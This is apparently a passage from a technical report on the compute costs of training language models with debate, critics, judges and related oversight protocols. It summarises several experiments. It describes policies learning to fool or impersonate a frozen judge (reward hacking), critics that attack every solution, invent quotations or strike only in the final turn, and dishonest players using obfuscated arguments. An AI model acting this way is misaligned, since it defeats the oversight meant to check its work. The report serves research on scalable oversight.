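Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than online updating to keep working as models improve, because a stronger policy also gives the judge stronger help. However, they did not compare the two methods directly. Their experiment tested debate against a frozen judge working alone, so it shows the danger of leaving a scorer fixed and unaided but provides little evidence about one that keeps learning.

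A developer may be able to combine debate with an online reward model. Asghari and colleagues suggest using debate, or an AI-written argument for one response, to help people make the comparisons that train the reward model. Debate would improve the labels, and the policy would have to write far fewer debates than if every rollout needed one, because a rater sees only one pair for every 32 responses.

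## What it costs to train a model by debate

Debate leaves the judge unchanged and uses the extra compute to criticise the policy's work. There are few published cost figures. One research team has itemised the costs of a small run, while Google DeepMind describes the procedure and results of its larger experiment in detail but not the compute.

### One training step

In the simplest form of debate, a step works as follows:

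1. The policy receives a question and a prompt to act as the generator. It reasons in private, then writes a solution for the judge to read.
2. The same policy receives the question, the visible solution and a prompt to act as the critic. It reasons in private again, then writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the solution's final answer is correct.
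4. The trainer turns the verdict into a reward for each player and updates the policy on both roles.

Kenton and colleagues, who ran the DeepMind experiment, sample eight verdicts on every debate. If $v$ out of $V$ verdicts favour the generator, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{generator}} = \frac{v}{V}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{v}{V}.$$

If six of eight votes favor the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gains what the generator loses. This incentive affects the critic's behavior more than its prompt does. One version of the prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the critic often did. By late in training it rarely conceded, whichever prompt it had.

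Reinforcement learning usually compares several attempts at the same task, which is awkward in a debate because the critic's task depends on the solution it receives. A mediocre critique of a terrible solution may win more votes than an excellent critique of a good one. Kenton and colleagues therefore sample several versions of one turn while holding any earlier turns fixed. For each question, the trainer picks that turn at random. If it picks the solution, the policy writes $G$ solutions and one critique of each, and learns only from the solutions. If it picks the critique, the policy writes one solution and $G$ critiques of it, and learns only from the critiques.

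An average question therefore takes $(G+1)/2$ solutions and $G$ critiques. Let $c$ be the cost of generating a critique, including the private reasoning, divided by the cost of generating a solution. Compared with a single-player step that writes $G$ solutions per question, generation in a debate step costs

$$\frac{(G+1)/2 + Gc}{G} \approx \frac{1}{2} + c.$$

With groups of 16, if a critique takes as much compute as a solution, generation for a debate step takes 1.53 times as much compute as for a single-player step. If a critique takes a quarter as much as a solution, the ratio falls to 0.78. But only half the questions in a debate step train the generator, and a developer ultimately wants only the generator's solutions. Measured per solution that the policy learns from, both ratios double, to 3.1 for the long critiques and 1.6 for the short ones.

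The number of verdicts per step doesn't change, because the judge still assesses $G$ rollouts for each question. The judge's only extra work is reading the critique.

### A $250 training run

Researchers have trained debaters only a few times. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) mentions just one earlier attempt to train them for oversight, by Ansh Radhakrishnan in 2023, which did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the passages of each story the debaters quoted.

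The model wrote two alternative speeches at each of a player's two turns, so each debate branched into four endings. The judge scored each ending, which gave three preferences per debate. Each round of training added 7,512 preferences, which required the judge to score about 10,000 endings. After two rounds, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such improvement. But the debaters did not choose the answers they argued for, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

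In 2026 Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B by debate on competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, or 512 debates. A debate had four visible turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a last reply from the critic. Each player also reasoned privately before its first turn, which made six outputs per debate, and the researchers capped each output at 768 tokens.

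If every output reaches the cap, a debate takes about 4,500 generated tokens. The policy also has to read about 10,000 tokens, since each turn starts from the question and the discussion so far. The update then processes about 8,000 tokens, because it covers the text that each player was replying to as well as what the player wrote. For 512 debates, at the prices of the commercial training service they used, the bill is:

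| | Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Generating text | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the weights | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |
| Total | | | $2.64 |

Wells and colleagues round this to $2.50 per step, or $250 for a 100-step run. Testing four versions of a debate three times each would cost about $3,000. Their first estimates were about ten times too low because they left out the group size.

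Weight updates make up 55% of this bill, although generation usually takes most of the time in a training run. The main reason is the 768-token cap, which rules out the very long outputs that leave machines waiting and keeps outputs short enough to generate cheaply in large batches. The customer also can't tell from a price per token how long any machine stood idle. A developer who trains a reasoning model on its own machines should expect generation to take most of the time again.

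The same prices and assumptions give the cost of single-player training, in which the policy reasons once, writes one solution and gets a verdict:

| 512 rollouts | Read | Generated | Trained on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.6 million | 0.8 million | 0.9 million | $0.63 |
| Solution and critique | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | 2.2 million | $1.50 |
| Four-turn debate | 5 million | 2 million | 4 million | $2.64 |

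A step of the four-turn debate takes a little over four times as much compute as a single-player step, and a step with only one critique takes 2.4 times as much. In this design, the generator learns from all 512 solutions in every case, so these ratios can be compared with the ratios of 1.6 to 3.1 for DeepMind's sampling method, although those cover only generation.

These ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts, which are already out of date. The service retired the model in June 2026. The same step would cost $9.63 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the closest replacement listed in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, it would cost $208. Outputs ten times as long would raise that to roughly $2,000. The service trains adapters on a fixed base model, so training the whole model would cost more.

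The estimate also leaves out the judge, which would add little to the cost unless it reasons at length and votes repeatedly. A judge that reads the question and the four visible turns processes about 3,300 tokens per debate. At Thinking Machines' price for a model with eight billion parameters, one short verdict on each of the 512 debates would cost about 40 cents, or 4% of the $9.63. Eight 1,000-token verdicts per debate would cost about $3.20 in total, a third as much as everything else in the step, even with the discount for rereading the same text.

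### Critics that attack everything

The generator's accuracy on new problems rose in all of these runs. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate did better than single-player training with the same judge but worse than training on the true answers, as the researchers had expected. With a copy of the original policy as the judge, the results were too close to tell the methods apart. That judge was almost always right at the start, which left debate little to improve. The comparison also used only one run of each kind.

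In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mostly because it had started rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In many debates it began by agreeing with the solution and attacked it only in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The rules encouraged this, since the critic had the last word and lost nothing by making a false accusation.

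The generator kept improving while the judge was rejecting good solutions, probably because rewards are compared within a group. Wells and colleagues subtract the group's average reward, separately for each role, so a judge that becomes harsher towards every solution lowers all the scores without changing which ones are above average. The generator can still learn as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones. This stops working if the critic wins nearly every debate, because the generator learns nothing from a group in which every solution scores zero.

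Kenton and colleagues also have reservations about these runs because the policy could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it with the 768-token cap. The cap reduced the compute the experiment needed, but it also made the experiment less like the training of a strong reasoning model.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The DeepMind team used a stronger policy and harder problems, similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had gone through supervised training but not reinforcement learning. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen and solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

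The team trained the whole policy rather than an adapter, and compared three sources of reward: the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and an automatic check against the true answer. The table shows the highest accuracy the policy reached with each reward on held-out problems.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
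| Check against the true answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. That gain is only about two percentage points, and it is less certain than the reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak suggests. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probability is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The size of the gap also depends on a single run with the true answers.

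After the peak, accuracy fell in single-player training, which uses the judge alone, as the policy learned to fool the judge, but it stayed near its highest value in debate, which adds a critic. In single-player training, the judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, while in debate the judge continued to check the solution step by step.

Long verdicts take a lot of compute to generate. Eight verdicts of 3,000 words come to 24,000 words, or about 32,000 tokens, for every rollout. The judge is smaller than the policy, but it may well generate more text. Single-player training uses less compute as the verdicts get shorter, but only because the judge is no longer evaluating properly.

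Debate also trained more slowly, because half of each batch trains the critic and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep two-player training stable. The paper doesn't give accelerator-hours for either method, and it reports progress as a percentage of the run, so nobody outside DeepMind can work out the ratio of compute used by the two methods.

Debate may need roughly 3 to 12 times as much generation as single-player training, if a critique takes as much compute as a solution and the groups have 16 members. The lower figure applies if the run only needs to make up for the generator's smaller share of the batch, which takes twice as many steps. The higher figure applies if a learning rate a quarter as large also makes each step a quarter as effective. That is probably too pessimistic, because a step's effectiveness is rarely proportional to the learning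 rate, but the experiment does not rule it out. Most of the extra generation comes from the additional steps, not the critiques, so a developer who kept training stable at the normal learning rate might save more compute than one who shortened the critiques. Leaving the critic untrained would also help, and results from the research group Arcadia Alignment suggest that this may be possible.

Some of the steps in the debate runs were unnecessary. In the run with a limit of 100 words per critique, Kenton and colleagues had the generator and critic each debate versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic stopped getting clearly better after about 25% of the run and the generator after about 40%. Accuracy also levelled off at about 40%, so the rest of the run added little.

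This comparison needs only the judge's verdicts, so a developer without true answers could use it to decide when to stop. But it can't distinguish a generator that wins more debates because it is learning to fool the judge from one that wins more because it is learning mathematics.

### Limits on the critic

Debate did not work in this experiment until the team restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without this restriction, the critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training does this by default with current models.

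The word limits tested for critiques were 50, 100 and 150. A critique that exceeded its limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. All three limits prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. But at 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text for emphasis and sometimes dominated the debate.

Word limits on critiques do little to reduce the cost of training, because they don't limit the critic's private reasoning. A 150-word critique is about 200 tokens, which is very little for the judge to read, but the critic may generate thousands of tokens before writing it. Limiting how long a batch waits for the slowest debate requires a separate cap on private reasoning.

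The drawback of the 150-word limit is that some mistakes take longer to explain. In their post, Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit may also keep out substantive criticism, so that the judge misses subtle flaws. Competition mathematics suits the limit because a single wrong step often invalidates a solution, and the critic can point to it in a sentence. One successful critique in the paper took about 80 words to explain that a cubic equation had only one real root where the solution needed three. An objection to a research plan or a large software change might depend on several facts from different places, and the judge would need to see them all.

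Even a critic that knows the truth may have trouble convincing the judge. In a separate test, the team trained only the critic, using true answers. The critic learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well when its reward depended on its own assessment of each solution, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on whether the judge reached the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, extra compute for the critic is partly wasted because the judge can't use what the critic finds.

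### A cheaper judge and a longer debate

The team also tested whether more debate can make up for less judging. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting each verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own. They compared training with no critique, with one critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

Each additional turn kept both the verdicts and the solutions accurate for longer. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

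A developer could therefore use less compute on the judge and put some of what is saved into the debate. If the judge normally writes 3,000 words per verdict, cutting this to 50 saves about 31,000 tokens over eight votes. If the judge has a quarter as many parameters as the policy, this saves enough compute for the policy to generate about 7,900 tokens. A rebuttal that takes fewer tokens than that, including the private reasoning, uses less compute than the shorter verdicts save.

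This leaves out the effect on the number of training steps. With three turns to choose from, the trainer picks the original solution for a third of the questions instead of half, so the policy needs 1.5 times as many steps to learn from the same number of solutions. Kenton and colleagues found that training also converges more slowly when the judge is less accurate. Together, these effects could easily cancel the savings.

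In the debates with the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question, and the generator answered in capital letters. The rebuttal seems to have helped by drawing the judge's attention back to the mathematics. That effect is an unreliable basis for a reward on tasks where the judge has fewer facts to check.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found that rebuttals add little for a judge that can reason. They tested five pairs of debater and weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. In three of the pairs, debate made the judge clearly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one critique gave nearly all of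 the benefit with less compute.

In the other two pairs, debate did not help. The critics were no better than the judges at recognising a correct solution, and the judges tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems in advance, which would cost very little compared with a training run. A single test might be misleading, because the policy gets stronger during training while the judge stays the same. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy began slightly weaker than the judge at solving the problems, so a test at that point might have led developers to reject a method that went on to work.

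### When the extra cost is worth paying

Debate is a poor choice for a developer who can measure accuracy. Single-player training reached 72.6% in fewer steps, and the developer could stop there. Debate's extra two points would rarely justify three times the compute. A developer who has true answers for the training problems could instead use them as the reward and reach 77.3%.

The 72.6% comes from using the true answers to choose the best point in each run. A developer without those answers would probably train for too long, because the reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, and would end up with a worse model than the table suggests. With debate, training too long wastes compute but does little damage to the model.

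If experts can grade a sample of outputs, using their grades is a cheaper way to find the peak. Grading 500 outputs at each of 20 points in a run takes 10,000 judgements. At $10 each, several times the price of an ordinary preference label, the grading costs $100,000. Tripling a run of 61,440 GPU-hours, the size of the Qwen-CUA run, adds about 123,000 GPU-hours, or $246,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. When the experts' grades are reliable, it makes more sense to pay for them and stop training near the peak. Debate is worth the extra compute mainly on tasks where even a careful expert would often be wrong, or would need days to grade each output.

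The DeepMind team tried two cheaper alternatives that did not give the judge an opponent's view of the solution, and neither worked. In one, the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, with roughly the same total number of verdicts, and the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the other, the generator had to present its work in short numbered steps that were easier for the judge to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

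The team also prompted the generator to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before, but it stayed there only with debate. As Kenton and colleagues say, this was a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct than one merely told to.

Training by debate adds nothing to the cost of using the finished model, because the model answers without a critic. A company that serves the model to millions of people can spread the training cost over all their requests. Running a debate, with eight long verdicts, for every question would be much harder to justify.

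Both Wells and colleagues and the DeepMind team trained their policies on mathematics, where a solution is either right or wrong and a good critic can often show which. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on more subjective tasks. Developers would most need debate for those tasks, but nobody has yet shown that accuracy is maintained on them.

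## How cost grows with debate length, and whether the critic must be trained

Adding turns to a single exchange raises the cost of a debate roughly in proportion, as long as the players don't reread old turns. Exploring several alternatives at every turn multiplies the cost with each turn. Theorists have designed protocols that follow one branch of an argument and still catch mistakes in the others, but the first attempt to train models on such a protocol failed. Leaving the critic untrained would be a simpler way to reduce the cost, but the two teams that have tested this reached opposite conclusions.

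### One exchange with more turns

The players write each turn once but may read it many times. Suppose a debate has $k$ turns of $t$ tokens each and a question of $q$ tokens. If each player rereads the whole discussion before every turn, the two of them write $kt$ tokens and read

$$kq + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,t,$$

which grows with the square of the number of turns. A player that keeps its KV cache only has to read what its opponent has just written. The table assumes a question of 200 tokens, turns of 600 tokens and no private reasoning.

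| Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read, starting over each turn | Tokens read, keeping caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 8 | 4,800 | 18,400 | 4,600 |
| 16 | 9,600 | 75,200 | 9,400 |

Wells and colleagues paid 40% as much to read a token as to write one. Without caches, reading would therefore cost more than writing in any debate of six or more turns. Caches prevent this, but they take up memory while the opponent writes.

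Training adds a further cost, because the trainer needs several versions of a turn to compare. With the method of Kenton and colleagues, which samples $G$ versions of one randomly chosen turn and continues each to the end, a question takes an average of

$$\frac{k-1}{2} + \frac{k+1}{2}\,G$$

outputs. Sampling $G$ alternatives at every turn would instead take $G + G^2 + \dots + G^k$. With groups of 16, the difference is enormous:

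| Turns | Outputs, alternatives at one turn | Outputs, alternatives at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.5 | 272 |
| 3 | 33 | 4,368 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 69,904 |

Even the method that takes less compute needs much more generation in longer debates, because the trainer picks the original solution for only one question in $k$. If all turns are equally long, each solution the policy learns from takes 3.1 times as much generation as in single-player training when the debate has two turns, 6.2 times when it has three and 10.4 times when it has four.

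### A study that explored every branch

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment built full trees of debates as a stand-in for training. They sampled many outputs instead of updating the model's weights, then calculated which outputs a player would use if it drew $n$ of them and kept the best, a procedure called best-of-N.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique:

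$$50 + 50 \times 50 + 50 \times 50 \times 20 = 52{,}550 \text{ calls.}$$

This cost about $500 per question, or about one cent per call. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each finished debate with a single word, "yes" or "no". The debate's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both words. Judging cost about $3 per question. One more turn, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls and about $9,500 per question.

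The team worked through each tree from the end. For every solution, it ranked the critiques by how far they lowered the judge's score, and calculated the average score if the critic used the best of $m$. It then ranked the solutions by these averages and calculated how often the best of $n$ would be correct. If an output ranks $r$th from the bottom in a pool of $N$, best-of-$n$ picks it with probability

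$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

The top solution out of 50 therefore has a 2% chance when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. The formula needs no new samples, so one tree is enough to test any combination of generator and critic strength, such as a strong generator against a weak critic.

The main tests used 28 questions, including programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, most of them hard for Sonnet. When the generator chose solutions by the judge's score alone, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose, so choosing among 10 or 20 samples was enough to produce reward hacking. Adding a critique removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

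Longer debates also use more tokens, which a developer could give to the generator instead. To compare the two uses, the team let the generator think for as many extra tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Strengthening the critic by using the best of 10 critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference to accuracy, and the same was true of rebuttals. The result held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen more randomly.

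Results varied around that average. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because it found an input on which the program failed. On another problem, where the critic could not find such an input, selecting the most damaging critique made the results worse.

One of the successful critiques shows that this may be little evidence that the judge was careful. The problem was to find the expected length of a random walk, and the program used a wrong formula. A weak critique left the judge's score at 0.59, while a strong one lowered it to 0 by working through a small case. The formula does fail on that case, giving 6 when the answer is 5, but the strong critique wrongly gave the answer as 4.

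### How far best-of-N can stand in for training

Best-of-N can only select behaviour that the model already shows fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that was almost absent at the start. Reinforcement learning also carries a trick from one question to the next, whereas the Arcadia method treats every question separately. In the DeepMind experiment, the policy that learned to impersonate the judge had found such a trick.

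The trees were so large that the debaters also had to work without private reasoning and the judge had to answer in one word. Without private reasoning, critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. In training, developers would probably use judges that reason. The one-word answers may matter less than the debaters' lack of private reasoning, though, because letting the judge reason on the programming problems changed little except that accuracy without a critic improved.

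The method is also poor at detecting small benefits from a better critic. As the critic selects more strongly, the result depends more on a few extreme critiques and gets noisier. Arcadia Alignment therefore calls the result on critics inconclusive. It regards success in such a test as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in their tests of untrained models, but in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about that work, they say rebuttals may still be useful in training.

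### Reusing shared openings

The 50,000 finished debates in an Arcadia tree contain only 50 different solutions, so most of their text is repeated. A system that saves the KV cache after each solution can generate all 50 critiques of it without processing that solution again. But the shared text has to come first in the prompt, because every cached token depends on the ones before it. If the prompt opens with instructions for the critic, a player in another role cannot reuse that cache.

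Repetition also wastes work in the training update, which usually processes each rollout separately. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTA*, arrange the rollouts as a tree and move through it one branch at a time:

1. The system processes the shared opening once and keeps the results.
2. It continues along one branch to the end, computes that rollout's contribution to the update, and discards the results for the part that no other rollout shares.
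3. It returns to the last fork and takes the next branch. Once it has finished every branch after a fork, it computes the combined contribution to the shared text.

Memory use then depends on the longest rollout, not the size of the whole tree. On a benchmark of conversations with tool-using agents, the rollouts contained 9.43 times as many tokens as the tree. A single training worker ran up to 8.31 times as fast as one that processed every rollout separately, but the complete training loop ran only 2.28 times as fast because it also included generation and other work.

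The savings from processing each shared passage of a debate only once depend on which turns are long. In a tree the size of Arcadia's, with a 200-token question and 600 tokens per turn, this reduces 100 million tokens to about 32 million. If solutions have 4,000 tokens and replies have 300, it reduces 240 million to 16 million. In both cases the debaters still have to write 50,000 rebuttals, so reuse reduces the processing each branch needs but doesn't change how fast the number of calls grows.

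### Following one branch of the argument

A judge would not need the whole tree if the critic could point to the branch that contains the mistake. In Irving and colleagues' original theory, finding that branch could take an honest player an exponential amount of work. A dishonest player could exploit this by quickly writing an argument whose flaw nobody can find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

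*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a way to limit the work of both the honest player and the judge. It considers tasks that a person could check in $T$ steps, some of which call for human judgement. One player writes out all the steps, the other names one that it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest player's work grows as $T \log T$, not much more than doing the task itself, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge's work grows only as $\log T$, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the task. The players can also question independent copies of each other, which makes it harder to lie consistently.

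People do not always give the same answer, and this makes the guarantee more expensive. Suppose that a small change in the probabilities of people's answers can change the probability of the final result by up to $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements then grows as $K^2$. It still doesn't depend on $T$, but a constant can be large. When one player disputes a step, the published protocol has the judge collect

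$$192 \times (150K)^2 \times \log 100$$

answers, or about 20 million when $K$ is 1. A practical version would need much looser tolerances than the ones in the proof.

The honest player also has to write out every step. If each claim rests on $q$ subclaims and the argument is $d$ levels deep, it ends in $q^d$ subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the number of human judgements to one in this case, but the total work still grows as $q^d$.

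Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, follows a single path through such an argument. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes, and the process repeats on that subclaim until the debate reaches one simple enough to check. The debate covers about $dq$ subclaims instead of $q^d$. This method also helps with obfuscated arguments, because an estimator that cannot find a hidden flaw can still assign lower probabilities.

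In return, the argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims must not overturn the main claim. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also depends on the estimator learning the right response to whatever strategy a dishonest prover has adopted.

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol applies to the same class of stable arguments and removes both other restrictions. The first player splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second player can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and wins the debate if the objection is correct. If it doesn't object, it picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

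In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose the first player says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. If the player says only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the second player can object. This sensitivity to errors, called *fractional block sensitivity* ($\rho$), is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

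An honest player with a suitable argument always wins, while a player who defends a false claim loses each debate with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever it does. The number of debates needed to catch a false claim therefore grows as $\rho^d$. The table uses $q = 99$ and $\rho = 4$.

| Levels | Subclaims at the bottom of the full tree | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a false claim | Fewest human judgements for 95% accuracy under any protocol |
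|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 | 15 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 | 58 |
| 4 | 96 million | 766 | 231 |

The last column comes from a lower bound that Li and colleagues also prove. The bound applies to any protocol that gets its information about human judgement only from answers to queries, so a faster method would have to use some additional structure in how people judge.

The cost still grows exponentially with the number of levels, and in training it would appear as a weak reward signal. With three levels, a policy might win 63 out of 64 debates while defending a wrong answer. In that case, 78% of groups of 16 debates would contain no losses, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The developer would have to run many debates on each answer or restrict the arguments to one or two levels.

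### Learning to play these games

The theorems describe what happens when the honest player follows the right strategy, but they do not show that training would find that strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the players don't initially know how the judge decides. It constructs cases in which two opponents can never learn the right answers, while two cooperating players can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes.

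They also find that a judge's errors can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the learner. For some problems that a learner could master after $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. In ordinary learning from labels, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus slower-growing terms. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a developer cannot assume a judge with a 1% error rate will produce a policy with a 1% error rate.

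In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator started as identical one-billion-parameter Llama models with separate weights. After each round of debates, the estimator was trained to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts of a stronger model, which stood in for the human. The prover was trained with GRPO every fifth round.

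None of the theory's main assumptions held:

- The estimator's probabilities should have become accurate, but its accuracy stayed at around 60% with no clear upward trend.
- The subclaims should have supported the main claim, but they often drifted away from it.
- The prover should have learned to exploit the estimator's errors, but it hardly changed, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero.
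- The verdicts on the final subclaims should have been reliable, but the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness.

Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest run used 200 GB of memory and took four days for 120 rounds, or 48 minutes per round.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and say that small models are not the whole explanation. The experiment does not settle this, because the prover barely moved from its starting point. It was scarcely learning, so its incentives did not lead it to a bad outcome. With 100 rounds, it would have had only 20 updates. The researchers also mention the small models, shallow debates and lack of any training signal for good subclaims as likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The result does show that a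 developer would have to pay for more than the debates, starting with reliable verdicts and an estimator that works before the prover begins to learn.

Li and colleagues expect the newer protocol to be easier to train because each player has a strategy that works against any opponent, but they have not tested this on models. The second player's strategy is a fixed rule for choosing subclaims, and it does not require knowing which ones are false. In principle, a program could play that role, so no critic would need to be trained.

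### Trained critics and fixed critics

Training the critic is worthwhile only if it leads to better solutions. A fixed critic needs no updates and leaves every question available for training the generator. The table compares trained and fixed critics for groups of 16. Its last two columns show the amount of generation per solution that the policy learns from, relative to training without a critic.

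| Critic | Average outputs per question | Solutions the policy learns from | If a critique costs as much as a solution | If it costs a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 solutions | 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 16 solutions, 16 critiques | 16 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Trained | 8.5 solutions, 16 critiques | 8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

A fixed critic might save more than this, because training only one player may not require the reduced learning rate that the DeepMind team used. It also need not take extra memory, since the starting policy could serve as the critic and many training runs already hold a frozen copy of it.

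The Arcadia results suggest that such a critic would be enough, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. In their preliminary runs with frozen critics, which they accessed through an API, debate did no better than training with the judge alone and sometimes did worse. They give no figures and do not name the critic model.

The Arcadia generator chose among at most 20 existing solutions, while the DeepMind policy changed over a long training run. A critic that handles the solutions a model writes today may miss the exploits it learns later. Kenton and colleagues write in their post that they suspect strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together are still a fixed source of reward, though perhaps one that takes longer to exploit.

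The critics may also have differed in strength relative to the judge. Arcadia's critic was the same model as its generator and much stronger than the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critics recognised correct solutions better than the judge did. With those critics, the improvement was 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. If DeepMind's frozen critics had little advantage over its reasoning judge, they would not have helped even at the start of training.

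The DeepMind result is more relevant to a long training run because it comes from reinforcement learning, but a preliminary finding without figures is weak evidence for a choice that could raise the cost of generation by half. The Arcadia result is better documented and shows that an untrained critic can stop a mild form of reward hacking.

Some options fall between a fixed critic and a trained one. A developer could use the current policy as the critic without training it for that role, so the critic would benefit from what the policy learns about the task. This requires the same amount of generation as a fixed critic. A developer could also train the critic for the first part of a run and then freeze it, since the DeepMind critic stopped clearly improving after about a quarter of the run. Neither team reports testing these options.

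A developer could instead collect several critiques of each solution from a fixed critic. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, one researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If this carries over to training, the money might be better spent on more critiques than on a better critic. Four critiques that each cost a quarter as much as a solution would bring the relative generation cost to 2.0, compared with 3.1 for a trained critic that writes long critiques.

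Directly comparing a trained critic with a fixed one would be inexpensive at a small scale. Wells and colleagues list a fixed critic among the controls missing from their experiment. They paid $250 for each run, so three repeats would have cost at most $750.

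## What iterated amplification costs

Like the longer debate protocols, iterated amplification breaks a hard question into a tree of easier ones. It keeps training costs down by expanding one level of the tree at a time and training the policy to answer everything below that level directly. The original experiments used only toy problems, and the main test with language models, OpenAI's work on summarising books, left out several parts of the algorithm.

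### The 2018 algorithm

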